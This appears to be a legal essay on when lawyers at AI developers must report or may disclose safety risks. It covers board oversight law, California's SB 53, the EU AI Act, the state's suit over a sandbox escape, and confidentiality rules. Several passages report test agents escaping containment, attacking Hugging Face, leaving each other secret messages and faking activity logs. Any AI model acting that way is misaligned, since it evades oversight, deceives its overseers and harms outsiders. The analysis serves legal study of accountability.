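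Shareholders almost always lost suits accusing directors of failing to oversee their company until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workers. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure requiring managers to report on it. They also alleged that managers had seen alarming inspection results that never reached the directors. The directors replied that the company had followed food safety regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream, and that following regulations in the factory did not show that the board had tried to oversee food safety.

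The Boeing decision of 2021 applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors heard about it mainly when managers chose to bring it up, and that the board treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed claims that the directors had no proper oversight system and that they had ignored the first crash as a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both decisions took the shareholders' allegations as true, and no court found after a trial that the directors had broken their duty, but the decisions show what a Delaware judge expects a board to have in place.

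On this reasoning, AI safety looks mission critical for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both sell little besides the use of their models, and they could lose their customers and perhaps their freedom to operate if a model killed people. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising. Shareholders would still struggle to prove that the board of a leading developer had no oversight system, because Delaware law requires only a good-faith attempt and these companies have formal safety procedures. They would do better to allege that directors had ignored a warning. Since the Hugging Face break-in, no director of a leading developer can plausibly claim not to know that a model being tested might attack outsiders.

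The usual reply is that *Caremark* concerns obedience to law and leaves business risk to the board. Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety regulation. Delaware's judges have protected directors who merely misjudged a risk, as they did when Citigroup lost billions on subprime mortgages. A 2022 decision about SolarWinds comes closest to AI. Hackers had put malicious code into the company's software, which as many as 18,000 customers then downloaded. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but dismissed the case because the directors had not broken any law or knowingly let the company break one, and their oversight, though poor, did not amount to bad faith.

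For AI, this reply is right about the law of a few years ago. It weakens whenever a legislature turns a safety practice into a legal duty, because a board that ignores the practice is then ignoring the law. Delaware law also treats directors who deliberately break the law because the fine is cheaper than compliance as disloyal to the company, even when the choice is profitable. A board that knowingly chose to pay a penalty under an AI statute rather than comply would therefore commit a fiduciary breach, which could be a separate ground for applying Part 205.

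In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have their own duty to pass serious warnings in their area up to their superiors or the board. This supports the breach assumed earlier in version B, but much depends on the officers' state of mind. If they knew that the results bore on whether the product might kill people and hid them to protect the release date, they were probably disloyal. If they honestly thought the results too preliminary to pass on, they were at most careless, and only gross carelessness breaches their duty of care. Company charters often shield directors and officers from paying damages for carelessness, but a breach is still a breach when no damages are owed, so Part 205 can still apply.

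OpenAI Group and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Ignoring the danger to those people altogether would be a breach. But the law protects directors who have no conflict of interest and inform themselves before striking a balance, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, not members of the public, can sue over the balance. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough.

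OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On questions of safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits. If they approved a dangerous release to meet a revenue target, they would probably break their duty even if no safety law forbade it. They could still argue that the mission favored releasing the model, which would be hard to disprove.

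### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the oldest state law on the most powerful AI models. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), legislators did not know enough to write detailed safety rules, so they let companies design their own precautions, made them disclose the evidence, and gave the state some means of checking it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

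The law's central term is "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways.

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
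- It evades the control of its developer or user.

It is unclear whether the model in the invented case meets this definition. An accident that killed 500 people would easily pass the threshold of 50, and the engineers' estimate makes it foreseeable. The harder question is whether the model causes the harm in a way the definition covers. A person who switched off a plant's alarms, knowing that this endangered lives and not caring, might be guilty of murder in California, but one who did it through carelessness might be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the list. It is unclear which of these people the model resembles. If the plant's operators had told it to leave the alarms on, it arguably evaded their control. If nobody had mentioned the alarms, it may simply have malfunctioned, and the risk of a malfunction could fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even if it killed 500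 people.

Even where the definition applies, SB 53 does not forbid the release. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments under the framework and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced this from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

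The duty to publish results matters for version B, where the company has stayed silent. If the tests were part of an assessment of catastrophic risk under the company's framework, releasing the model without a summary of the results would break the law. If the engineers ran them for some other purpose, it might not. A lawyer would have to ask why the engineers ran the tests, and managers have an obvious reason to say they were not part of the assessment.

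The duty to comply with the framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal obligation. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not release a model until an outside evaluator has checked it. No statute requires that check, but a developer that releases the model without it has violated SB 53, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking promises of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported one accusation in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high hacking ability, and the Midas Project alleged that the company had not used them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were unnecessary for this model and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous".

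A second accusation looks stronger because the promise was more definite. In a new framework in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assign each model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. It then released several models without publishing any tiers, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI assessed the models under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project objected that this framework had no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. California does not appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53 so far.

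These disputes suggest that SB 53 gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company whose framework forbids a release can sometimes rewrite the framework instead of fixing the model. A lawyer should check whether the company released the model before amending the framework, because a later amendment doesn't undo the violation.

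### Incidents that the state laws miss

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. They are injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

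*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the Hugging Face break-in and concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. Nobody had been hurt, so only deception could qualify, and it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to hack, not whether they would deceive it. Arnold and Llerena found increased catastrophic risk the hardest part to prove, because a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass injury.

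The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local reports that the outside evaluator METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But this is weak evidence that catastrophic risk increased. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour.

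A lawyer at OpenAI who had learned of the break-in before anyone else could therefore have reasonably argued that SB 53 did not require a report to the state. OpenAI seems to have been dissatisfied with this result. It had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its amended form on January 1, 2027, will not close this gap. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have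 made version C illegal. The amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the dangers of AI directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

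A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories must decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. They must send a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, even if nobody died. Something like the Hugging Face break-in is therefore more likely to be reportable in Europe. However, one of the models involved was unreleased, and the Act mainly concerns models on the market.

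In version C, the release might be lawful in California and unlawful in Europe. A developer that had done nothing about a 2 percent chance of 500 deaths would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk. It would have a better argument if it had published a standard that tolerated such odds and regulators had accepted that standard. It could also argue that an accident at a single plant is too local to be a systemic risk.

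### Does state AI law count under Part 205?

Federal law could override the state statutes but had not done so by September 2026, when Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Lawyers therefore have to treat SB 53 as binding unless Congress or a court displaces it. If federal rules on incident reporting are adopted, California can designate one that is at least as strict as its own, so that developers need not report under both.

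It is less certain whether a breach of SB 53 is a "similar" violation under Part 205. FindLaw notes that the category includes breaches of state as well as federal law. The SEC took the phrase from Section 307, where Congress listed violations of securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and similar violations. Courts usually limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the items before it. On that reading, a violation must resemble deceiving investors or betraying the company, and a safety offence that resembles neither would fall outside the category. A broader reading could include violations of any law of comparable seriousness.

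The narrower reading seems better, and it covers only some violations of SB 53. A false statement about catastrophic risk closely resembles securities fraud, as does Cruise's false report to its regulator. Hiding an incident from the state is also deceptive. Breaking a published framework is less like fraud, although investors may have relied on the framework. Missing a filing deadline by a week resembles neither fraud nor disloyalty.

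The violation must also be material, and a $1 million penalty means little to a company with billions in revenue. A lawyer could argue that the violation is material because the company might lose customers or government contracts. But because the meaning of "similar" is unsettled, a prudent lawyer could often conclude in good faith that Part 205 did not apply. A breach of the EU's AI Act does not count, since Part 205 covers only American law. It could still matter indirectly if a large fine were likely and the company misled investors about it.

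The state conduct rules avoid this problem because they apply whether or not a violation resembles fraud. A California lawyer who knows that the company has broken its framework needs to consider only whether the breach is likely to substantially injure the company. The state rules, which cover more lawyers, may therefore also cover more violations of SB 53.

### California's suit against OpenAI

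A safety failure can also break laws that have nothing to do with AI. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. Its caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section that lets a public body act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or interferes with a whole community. The caption does not cite SB 53. The Attorney General wants a court to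 order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The first of the two accusations in the complaint is deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

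The other accusation is that the testing itself endangered the public. Bonta alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has so far responded in a press statement, in which its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

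For lawyers at AI companies, the deception claim is the more familiar one. If a company promises constant oversight but doesn't provide it, a state can call the promise deceptive whether or not an AI statute applies. Version A would be vulnerable to this claim even if investors had never seen the statement.

The nuisance claim could change much more, because it treats exposing the public to danger as a wrong in itself. There is some precedent in California, where a state appeals court in 2017 upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when selling it was legal. The court relied on evidence that the companies had known of the danger and promoted the paint anyway. Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court reversed a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it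 feared that nuisance law would otherwise displace the rules on dangerous products. Testing software inside a company is also unlike selling paint to millions of households, though the harm to Hugging Face shows that the effects of the testing reached outside the company.

Florida has tried a wider range of claims. In June 2026 it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm that it blames on ChatGPT, alleging negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance as well as deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that the defendants knew ChatGPT was dangerous.

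Negligence is the claim closest to version C. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Version C is expected to cause ten deaths. American transport regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected harm is about $130 million, not counting injuries or damage to the plant. If the developer could fix the alarm problem by delaying the release for a month at a cost of $50 million, releasing on schedule would be negligent by this test.

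Negligence gives a victim a claim only after an injury. When a company releases an AI system, nobody has been hurt yet, so nobody can sue for negligence, and it is doubtful that the company has violated any law. A lawyer who reads the reporting rules literally therefore has nothing to report, even though a jury may see the same release as plainly wrongful after an accident.

Criminal law is of little use against accidental attacks. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately broken into Hugging Face in the same way, it would likely have violated the main federal hacking statute. But that crime requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the Hugging Face intrusion.

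Lawyers need not wait for a judgment in the California case, because the test under Part 205 is whether a violation is reasonably likely, and a court could accept the nuisance theory. At present, though, a careful lawyer could reasonably doubt that a developer with similar testing practices is breaking the law. If Bonta wins, that doubt will be much harder to defend, and a test report that triggers no duty today could trigger one.

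### What remains lawful

The table applies these laws to the invented case, assuming the developer is large, operates in California and sells in Europe. Version C is lawful by definition, so its column lists the conditions it must meet to stay lawful.

| Source of law | Version A: false safety statement | Version B: results kept from the board, nothing said in public | Version C stays lawful only if |
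|---|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Violation if the statement is material and managers knew it was false | Usually none, unless silence makes another statement misleading | The company's other statements to investors are not misleading |
| Fiduciary duty | Probable breach by managers who lied | Probable breach if managers hid results they knew were serious | Directors acted in good faith and, at OpenAI, did not put profit before safety |
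| SB 53 | Violation if the statement concerns catastrophic risk | Possible violation if the law required a summary of the results | The company followed its framework and published any summary required |
| EU AI Act | Possible violation | Possible violation if the company did not assess and mitigate a systemic risk | The risk is not systemic, or the company mitigated it enough |
| Unfair competition, nuisance and negligence | Probably a deceptive practice | Uncertain | Courts do not treat the release as a public nuisance, and nobody has yet been hurt |

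## When a lawyer may or must warn outsiders

Suppose the lawyer in the invented case has told everyone inside the company who could stop the release, and the company is going ahead anyway. The chemical plant's owner, a regulator and a journalist are all outsiders, so the lawyer may not tell them unless an exception to confidentiality applies. Most of the exceptions that let a lawyer prevent harm concern financial harm and require a violation of law, but one concerns deaths and, in its usual form, requires no violation.

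### Exceptions for financial harm

Part 205 lets a lawyer give confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent if the lawyer reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial injury to the finances or property of the company or its investors. The second is to stop the company from lying to the SEC in an investigation or proceeding. The third is to repair the financial damage from a violation that the company used the lawyer's services to commit. Koniak and colleagues think the necessity requirement rules out going to the SEC before the board has had a chance to respond.

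In version A, where the public safety statement is false, the lawyer could tell the SEC if investors stood to lose heavily. The danger to people at the plant would not be enough. The lawyer also could not use this provision to warn the plant's owner, since it permits disclosure only to the SEC.

The ABA added its own financial exceptions in August 2003, by 218 votes to 201. Model Rules 1.6(b)(2) and (3) let a lawyer disclose a client's crime or fraud to prevent or repair substantial injury to someone else's finances or property, if the client used the lawyer's services to further it. The lawyer can tell whoever needs to know, including customers. These exceptions could cover a lawyer who wrote the false statement, but not one who only read it.

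Rule 1.13(c), which the ABA adopted at the same meeting, lets an organization's lawyer disclose what is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organization, even if Rule 1.6 would not allow it. The lawyer must first have reported the matter up within the organization, and its highest authority must have insisted on, or failed to deal with, something that is "clearly a violation of law". The lawyer must also reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to cause that injury. Lawyers hired to investigate the suspected violation, or to defend the organization over it, cannot use this exception.

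Rule 1.13(c) lets a lawyer disclose a company's confidential information to outsiders in order to protect the company. That makes sense if the directors are looting it. The rule is less useful for AI safety because it requires a clear violation of law that is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury. Few violations of the new AI laws are clear, and a $1 million penalty would not substantially injure a leading developer.

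Permission to disclose can also become a duty. Under Model Rule 4.1(b), a lawyer must disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 forbids disclosure. If Rule 1.6 permitted disclosure and the lawyer in version A kept negotiating customer contracts based on the false statement, the lawyer would have to correct the statement or stop work.

### The exception for deaths

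Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) permits a lawyer to reveal what is necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The rule applies regardless of who causes the harm or whether causing it is illegal.

The rule used to be much narrower. From 1983, a lawyer could warn outsiders only to prevent a criminal act by the client that was likely to cause "imminent" death or substantial bodily harm. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* gives the example of a company that has spilled plutonium and will do nothing about it. The plutonium will poison the groundwater, but perhaps not for years, so the lawyer had to keep quiet. In August 2001, the ABA's delegates voted to drop the requirements that the act be criminal and the harm imminent. At the same meeting, they refused to let lawyers disclose client fraud.

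Under the official comment to the rule, harm is "reasonably certain" if someone will suffer it imminently, or if there is "a present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. In the comment's example, a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may alert the authorities if drinking the water carries a present and substantial risk of a deadly or disabling disease. OBLIC's *Rule 1.6* (2019), an insurer's copy of Ohio's rule, has the same example without the word "accidentally".

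This example is encouraging for a lawyer at an AI developer who wants to warn outsiders, because the client is a polluter rather than a murderer, the harm is in the future, and the victims are not yet known.

### How likely must the deaths be?

Version C has a 2 percent chance of causing 500 deaths, an expected toll of ten. A discharge that is 95 percent likely to kill one person has an expected toll of 0.95. The words "reasonably certain death" seem to fit the discharge but not version C, even though version C is more than ten times as deadly on average.

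The ABA chose "reasonably certain", which in ordinary English means close to sure, rather than "serious risk" or "likely", the word the SEC used in Part 205. On this reading, a lawyer may warn of a probable harm to one person but not of an improbable harm, even if it would affect 500 people.

The other reading relies on the comment. A threat can be substantial without being probable, and people usually judge a threat by both its odds and how much harm it could do. The toxic-waste example offers some support, because the comment refers to the risk to "a person who drinks the water". Suppose 50,000 people drink the water and each independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying from it. Suppose also that the accident in version C would kill all 500 people in a group near the plant.

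| | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies | Risk to each exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version C | 10 | 2% | 2% |
| Discharge that threatens one person | 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| Contaminated town water | 10 | More than 99.9% | 0.02% |

Each person in version C faces 100 times the risk that each drinker does. If the drinker's risk is substantial, it is hard to see why the larger risk is not. A defender of the strict reading can reply that somebody in the town will almost certainly die, whereas in version C there is a 98 percent chance that nobody will. That is a fair reading of the words, but it makes the lawyer's freedom to warn depend on whether ten expected deaths would come separately or all at once, which has little to do with how much good a warning would do.

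A better argument for the strict reading is that a test based on expected deaths would allow too much disclosure. Car makers, airlines and hospitals all run small risks of killing many people, so their lawyers could disclose almost anything. However, the lawyer must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. Announcing that cars crash would save no one because everyone already knows it, but a warning could help the plant's owner, who doesn't know that the model switches off alarms.

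Flatt (2020), in *Disclosing the Danger*, applied a similar calculation to climate change. Dividing the world's yearly greenhouse gas emissions by an estimate of the yearly deaths from climate change gives one death for roughly every 130,000 tons. By that measure, the 2007 emissions of one coal-fired power plant in Georgia caused about 190 deaths. Flatt acknowledged that the figures were crude, but argued that the exception could cover large emitters. No state supreme court had applied it to them.

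Flatt's argument helps with delayed deaths and anonymous victims. It helps less with version C, because emissions on that scale, like the contaminated water, are nearly certain to cause some deaths. Flatt also cites *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), in which the Illinois Supreme Court treated a hazardous waste site as an imminent threat even though it was unclear whether the harm would ever occur. That case is closer to version C, but the court was deciding whether to shut down the site, not whether a lawyer could reveal a secret.

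The strict reading therefore looks somewhat more likely to prevail, though a disciplinary body might hesitate to punish a lawyer who relied on the other reading in good faith to warn people. The lawyer should first try to change the client's mind, and should then disclose no more than necessary. Telling the plant's owner about the alarms might be enough, while publishing the whole test report would be hard to justify.

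A client does not lose attorney-client privilege when its lawyer gives a permitted warning. In *Purcell v. District Attorney* (1997), a Massachusetts lawyer had revealed that a client planned to set fire to an apartment building, and prosecutors wanted the lawyer to testify against the client. The state's highest court set aside the order requiring that testimony. Koniak and colleagues explain that the court treated the lawyer's freedom to warn as a separate question from whether a court could use the client's words as evidence.

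### Spaulding v. Zimmerman

The best-known case about confidentiality and a life in danger involved no crime. In 1956 a car crash in Minnesota injured David Spaulding, who was 20 and still a minor under state law. He sued, and a doctor who examined him for the defense found an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery from the heart, which Spaulding's own doctors had missed. The doctor wrote that it might grow and burst, which would kill Spaulding. The defense lawyers settled the case for $6,500 without telling him about the aneurysm. He learned of it about two years later, at a medical check-up for the army reserve, and had surgery.

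In 1962 the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed Spaulding to reopen the settlement, but on a narrow ground. Because he was a minor, the settlement had needed a judge's approval, and the defense had not told the judge about the aneurysm. The court thought the defense lawyers had no duty to tell Spaulding himself during negotiations, so an adult in his position might have had no remedy.

Under the ABA's 1983 rule, the lawyers in Spaulding's case would have had to stay silent unless their clients agreed to disclosure, because nobody was committing a crime. Under the current rule, they could speak if his death was "reasonably certain", but the doctor had written only that the artery might burst. Few people would now defend a reading that forbade the warning until his death became probable. If a serious possibility of death is enough to permit a warning in Spaulding's case, lawyers for an AI developer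 can reasonably ask how small a possibility would still permit one.

The cases differ in other ways. Spaulding was one identifiable person with a treatable condition, and warning him would mainly have cost the defendants a larger settlement. A warning in version C could make the developer lose a product, and the people near the plant would probably never have been harmed even without it. These differences may explain why a lawyer would be slower to give the warning, but they are not a reason for the rule to forbid it.

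Under the current rule, a lawyer "may" speak but doesn't have to. In most states, the defense lawyers could stay silent today without breaking Rule 1.6.

### The states and England

By Flatt's count in 2020, 37 states permitted lawyers to disclose information to prevent death or serious injury, 12 required it and Massachusetts had a mixture of the two. In five of the 12 (Florida, Illinois, North Dakota, Tennessee and Washington), the duty applied even if no crime was involved. Under the comment published by North Dakota Courts, the lawyer in the toxic-waste example "must" tell the authorities. The Illinois Supreme Court applied that state's duty to a company lawyer in *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), which concerned dangerous dialysis machines.

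The other seven states that require disclosure, including New Jersey and Texas, do so only when someone is breaking the law. Some states that allow disclosure without requiring it also limit it to cases involving a crime. Under the Kansas 16th Judicial District's *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*, a lawyer may disclose to prevent any crime by the client, but the rule has no exception for dangerous conduct that is legal.

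| State | May or must the lawyer disclose? | What the lawyer must be preventing | Does it cover version C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | May | A criminal act likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm | No |
| New York | May | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, or a crime by the client | Only on the broad reading |
| Illinois and Washington | Must | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | Only on the broad reading |
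| New Jersey | Must | A criminal, illegal or fraudulent act likely to cause death, substantial bodily harm or substantial financial injury | No |
| Texas | Must | A criminal or fraudulent act by the client, clearly established as likely, that is likely to cause death or substantial bodily harm | No |

Washington matters for AI because Microsoft has its headquarters there. If the broad reading is right, a Washington lawyer at Microsoft who learned of something like version C would have to warn people and could face discipline for staying silent. Disciplinary bodies in the mandatory states may be reluctant to adopt the broad reading, because every lawyer who misjudged a small risk would then have broken the rules.

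California's rule matters most, and it is among the least helpful. The State Bar of California describes the exception as a balance between keeping clients' confidences and preventing criminal acts that are likely to kill or seriously injure someone. If the release is legal, the lawyer must keep the secret even if many people might die. California also omitted the permission in Model Rule 1.13(c) to report outside the organization, so a lawyer who has reported to the board without success may resign but may not tell outsiders. Even when a crime is likely to kill someone, the lawyer should first, if reasonable, try to talk the client out of it and explain that the lawyer can disclose it.

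In a few cases, concealing a danger is itself a crime in California. Under section 387 of the state's Penal Code, a company or manager who knows of a "serious concealed danger" in a product must warn affected employees and inform the workplace safety agency, usually within 15 days. The danger must fall under some agency's authority and create a "substantial probability" of death or serious injury. If an accident is highly probable, a lawyer might use this law to invoke the exception for criminal acts. The law would not help much if the chance of an accident were 2 percent, because the exception also requires that the crime be likely to cause death or serious harm.

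A lawyer who works for a developer in San Francisco will normally come under California's rules. Rule 8.5, on choice of law, applies the rules of the place where the lawyer acts, unless the "predominant effect" of the conduct is somewhere else. If the chemical plant were in Illinois, the lawyer could argue that a warning would have its main effect there, so Illinois's mandatory rule would apply. But the warning would also affect the developer in California, where the duty of confidentiality is set by statute as well as by a conduct rule. Rule 8.5 might not override the statute, and few lawyers would want to risk their licence on the argument that it does.

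English solicitors, including those at Google DeepMind in London, must also keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. Their regulator accepts in its guidance that a solicitor may be justified in disclosing information to prevent a crime likely to cause serious bodily harm, but treats this as a reason for leniency rather than a right to disclose. English courts recognize a public-interest defense to claims for breach of confidence. In *W v Egdell* (1989), the Court of Appeal excused a psychiatrist who had sent a report on a dangerous patient to the hospital, although the patient's solicitors had commissioned it. The defense does not require a crime, so it might cover dangers that break no law. But the case concerned a doctor, and English law protects privileged communications with a lawyer almost absolutely.

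### Does Part 205 override state confidentiality?

Part 205 permits some disclosures to the SEC that California forbids. The SEC wrote that its rule prevails over conflicting state rules, and that no state may discipline a lawyer who complies with it in good faith. In July 2003, the Washington State Bar Association warned its members not to rely on the SEC's position. It argued that the rules did not conflict, since a lawyer could obey both by saying nothing. The next month, a committee of the California bar questioned whether Congress had given the SEC the power to override state rules at all.

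The SEC's general counsel answered that a state may not punish lawyers for using discretion that federal law gives them. Koniak and colleagues make the best argument for this view. They argue that Part 205 contains no confidentiality rule of its own, so its permission to disclose would have no purpose unless it overrode state rules that forbid disclosure.

Moser and Keller (2004), in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307*, were less sure, pointing to a Senate debate in which John Edwards, the section's main sponsor, said it created no obligation to report anything outside the company. Koniak and colleagues replied that Edwards was describing what lawyers would be required to do, which left the SEC free to permit outside reporting. This reply seems right, because allowing lawyers to report outside the company does not oblige them to do so.

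A California lawyer who reports to the SEC still risks discipline. The state's constitution forbids its agencies to set aside a state statute as contrary to federal law until an appellate court has done so. The court that disciplines California lawyers might therefore have to rule against the lawyer, who would then have to win on appeal. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco found that the SEC's rules overrode California's, but the case concerned what evidence a fired general counsel could use at trial, and it did not settle the question for the disciplinary court.

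Even if the SEC is right, its rule protects only disclosures to the SEC about financial harm. A California lawyer who is allowed to tell the SEC that investors may lose money could still be forbidden to tell workers that they may be killed.

### Noisy withdrawal

The noisy withdrawal proposal in the SEC's November 2002 draft would have required an outside lawyer who had reported a material violation inside the company without result to resign if the violation was continuing or about to happen and was likely to cause substantial financial injury. The lawyer would then have had to tell the SEC within one business day that they had withdrawn for "professional considerations", and to disown any document in the company's SEC filings that they had helped prepare and now believed was misleading. In-house lawyers could have kept their jobs but would have had to stop working on the matter.

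In January 2003 the SEC proposed an alternative under which the company itself would report the withdrawal and its circumstances within two business days. The SEC has never adopted either version.

Moser and Keller, both active in the ABA's work on the rule, argued that mandatory withdrawal would turn trusted advisers into informers and that managers would tell them less. Some lawyers would avoid asking hard questions, while others would resign too early, just when the company most needed advice. A mistaken resignation could set off an SEC investigation and a shareholder lawsuit, so directors might give in to a lawyer they reasonably thought was wrong. Moser and Keller admitted that nobody could prove these harms would occur, but thought the reformers should have to prove that they would not.

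Koniak and colleagues replied that companies consult lawyers because they cannot do business without them. Lawyers could already reveal confidences to defend themselves or to collect their fees, and privilege had never covered communications that further a crime or fraud. New Jersey required lawyers to disclose some illegal acts, and there was no evidence that companies avoided lawyers there or told them less.

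The comparison with New Jersey is useful but weaker than it looks. Koniak and colleagues complained that state bars almost never discipline lawyers at large firms. If so, clients in New Jersey may have carried on as before because nobody enforced the rule. A federal rule that the SEC enforced might have frightened them more.

Permission to disclose can give a lawyer some leverage even without a duty to disclose. In December 2003 the law firm Akin Gump told directors of TV Azteca, a Mexican broadcaster, that it had withdrawn because executives would not disclose certain transactions. The firm reserved the right to inform the SEC, and the independent directors reportedly began an investigation. Moser and Keller took this as a sign that the existing rules were enough, but it is only one case, and the firm was willing to give up a client.

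Noisy withdrawal would have suited AI in one respect, because the lawyer could have signalled to the SEC that something was wrong without having to explain a model's behaviour. But the proposal depended on a violation and a financial injury, so it would not have covered version C.

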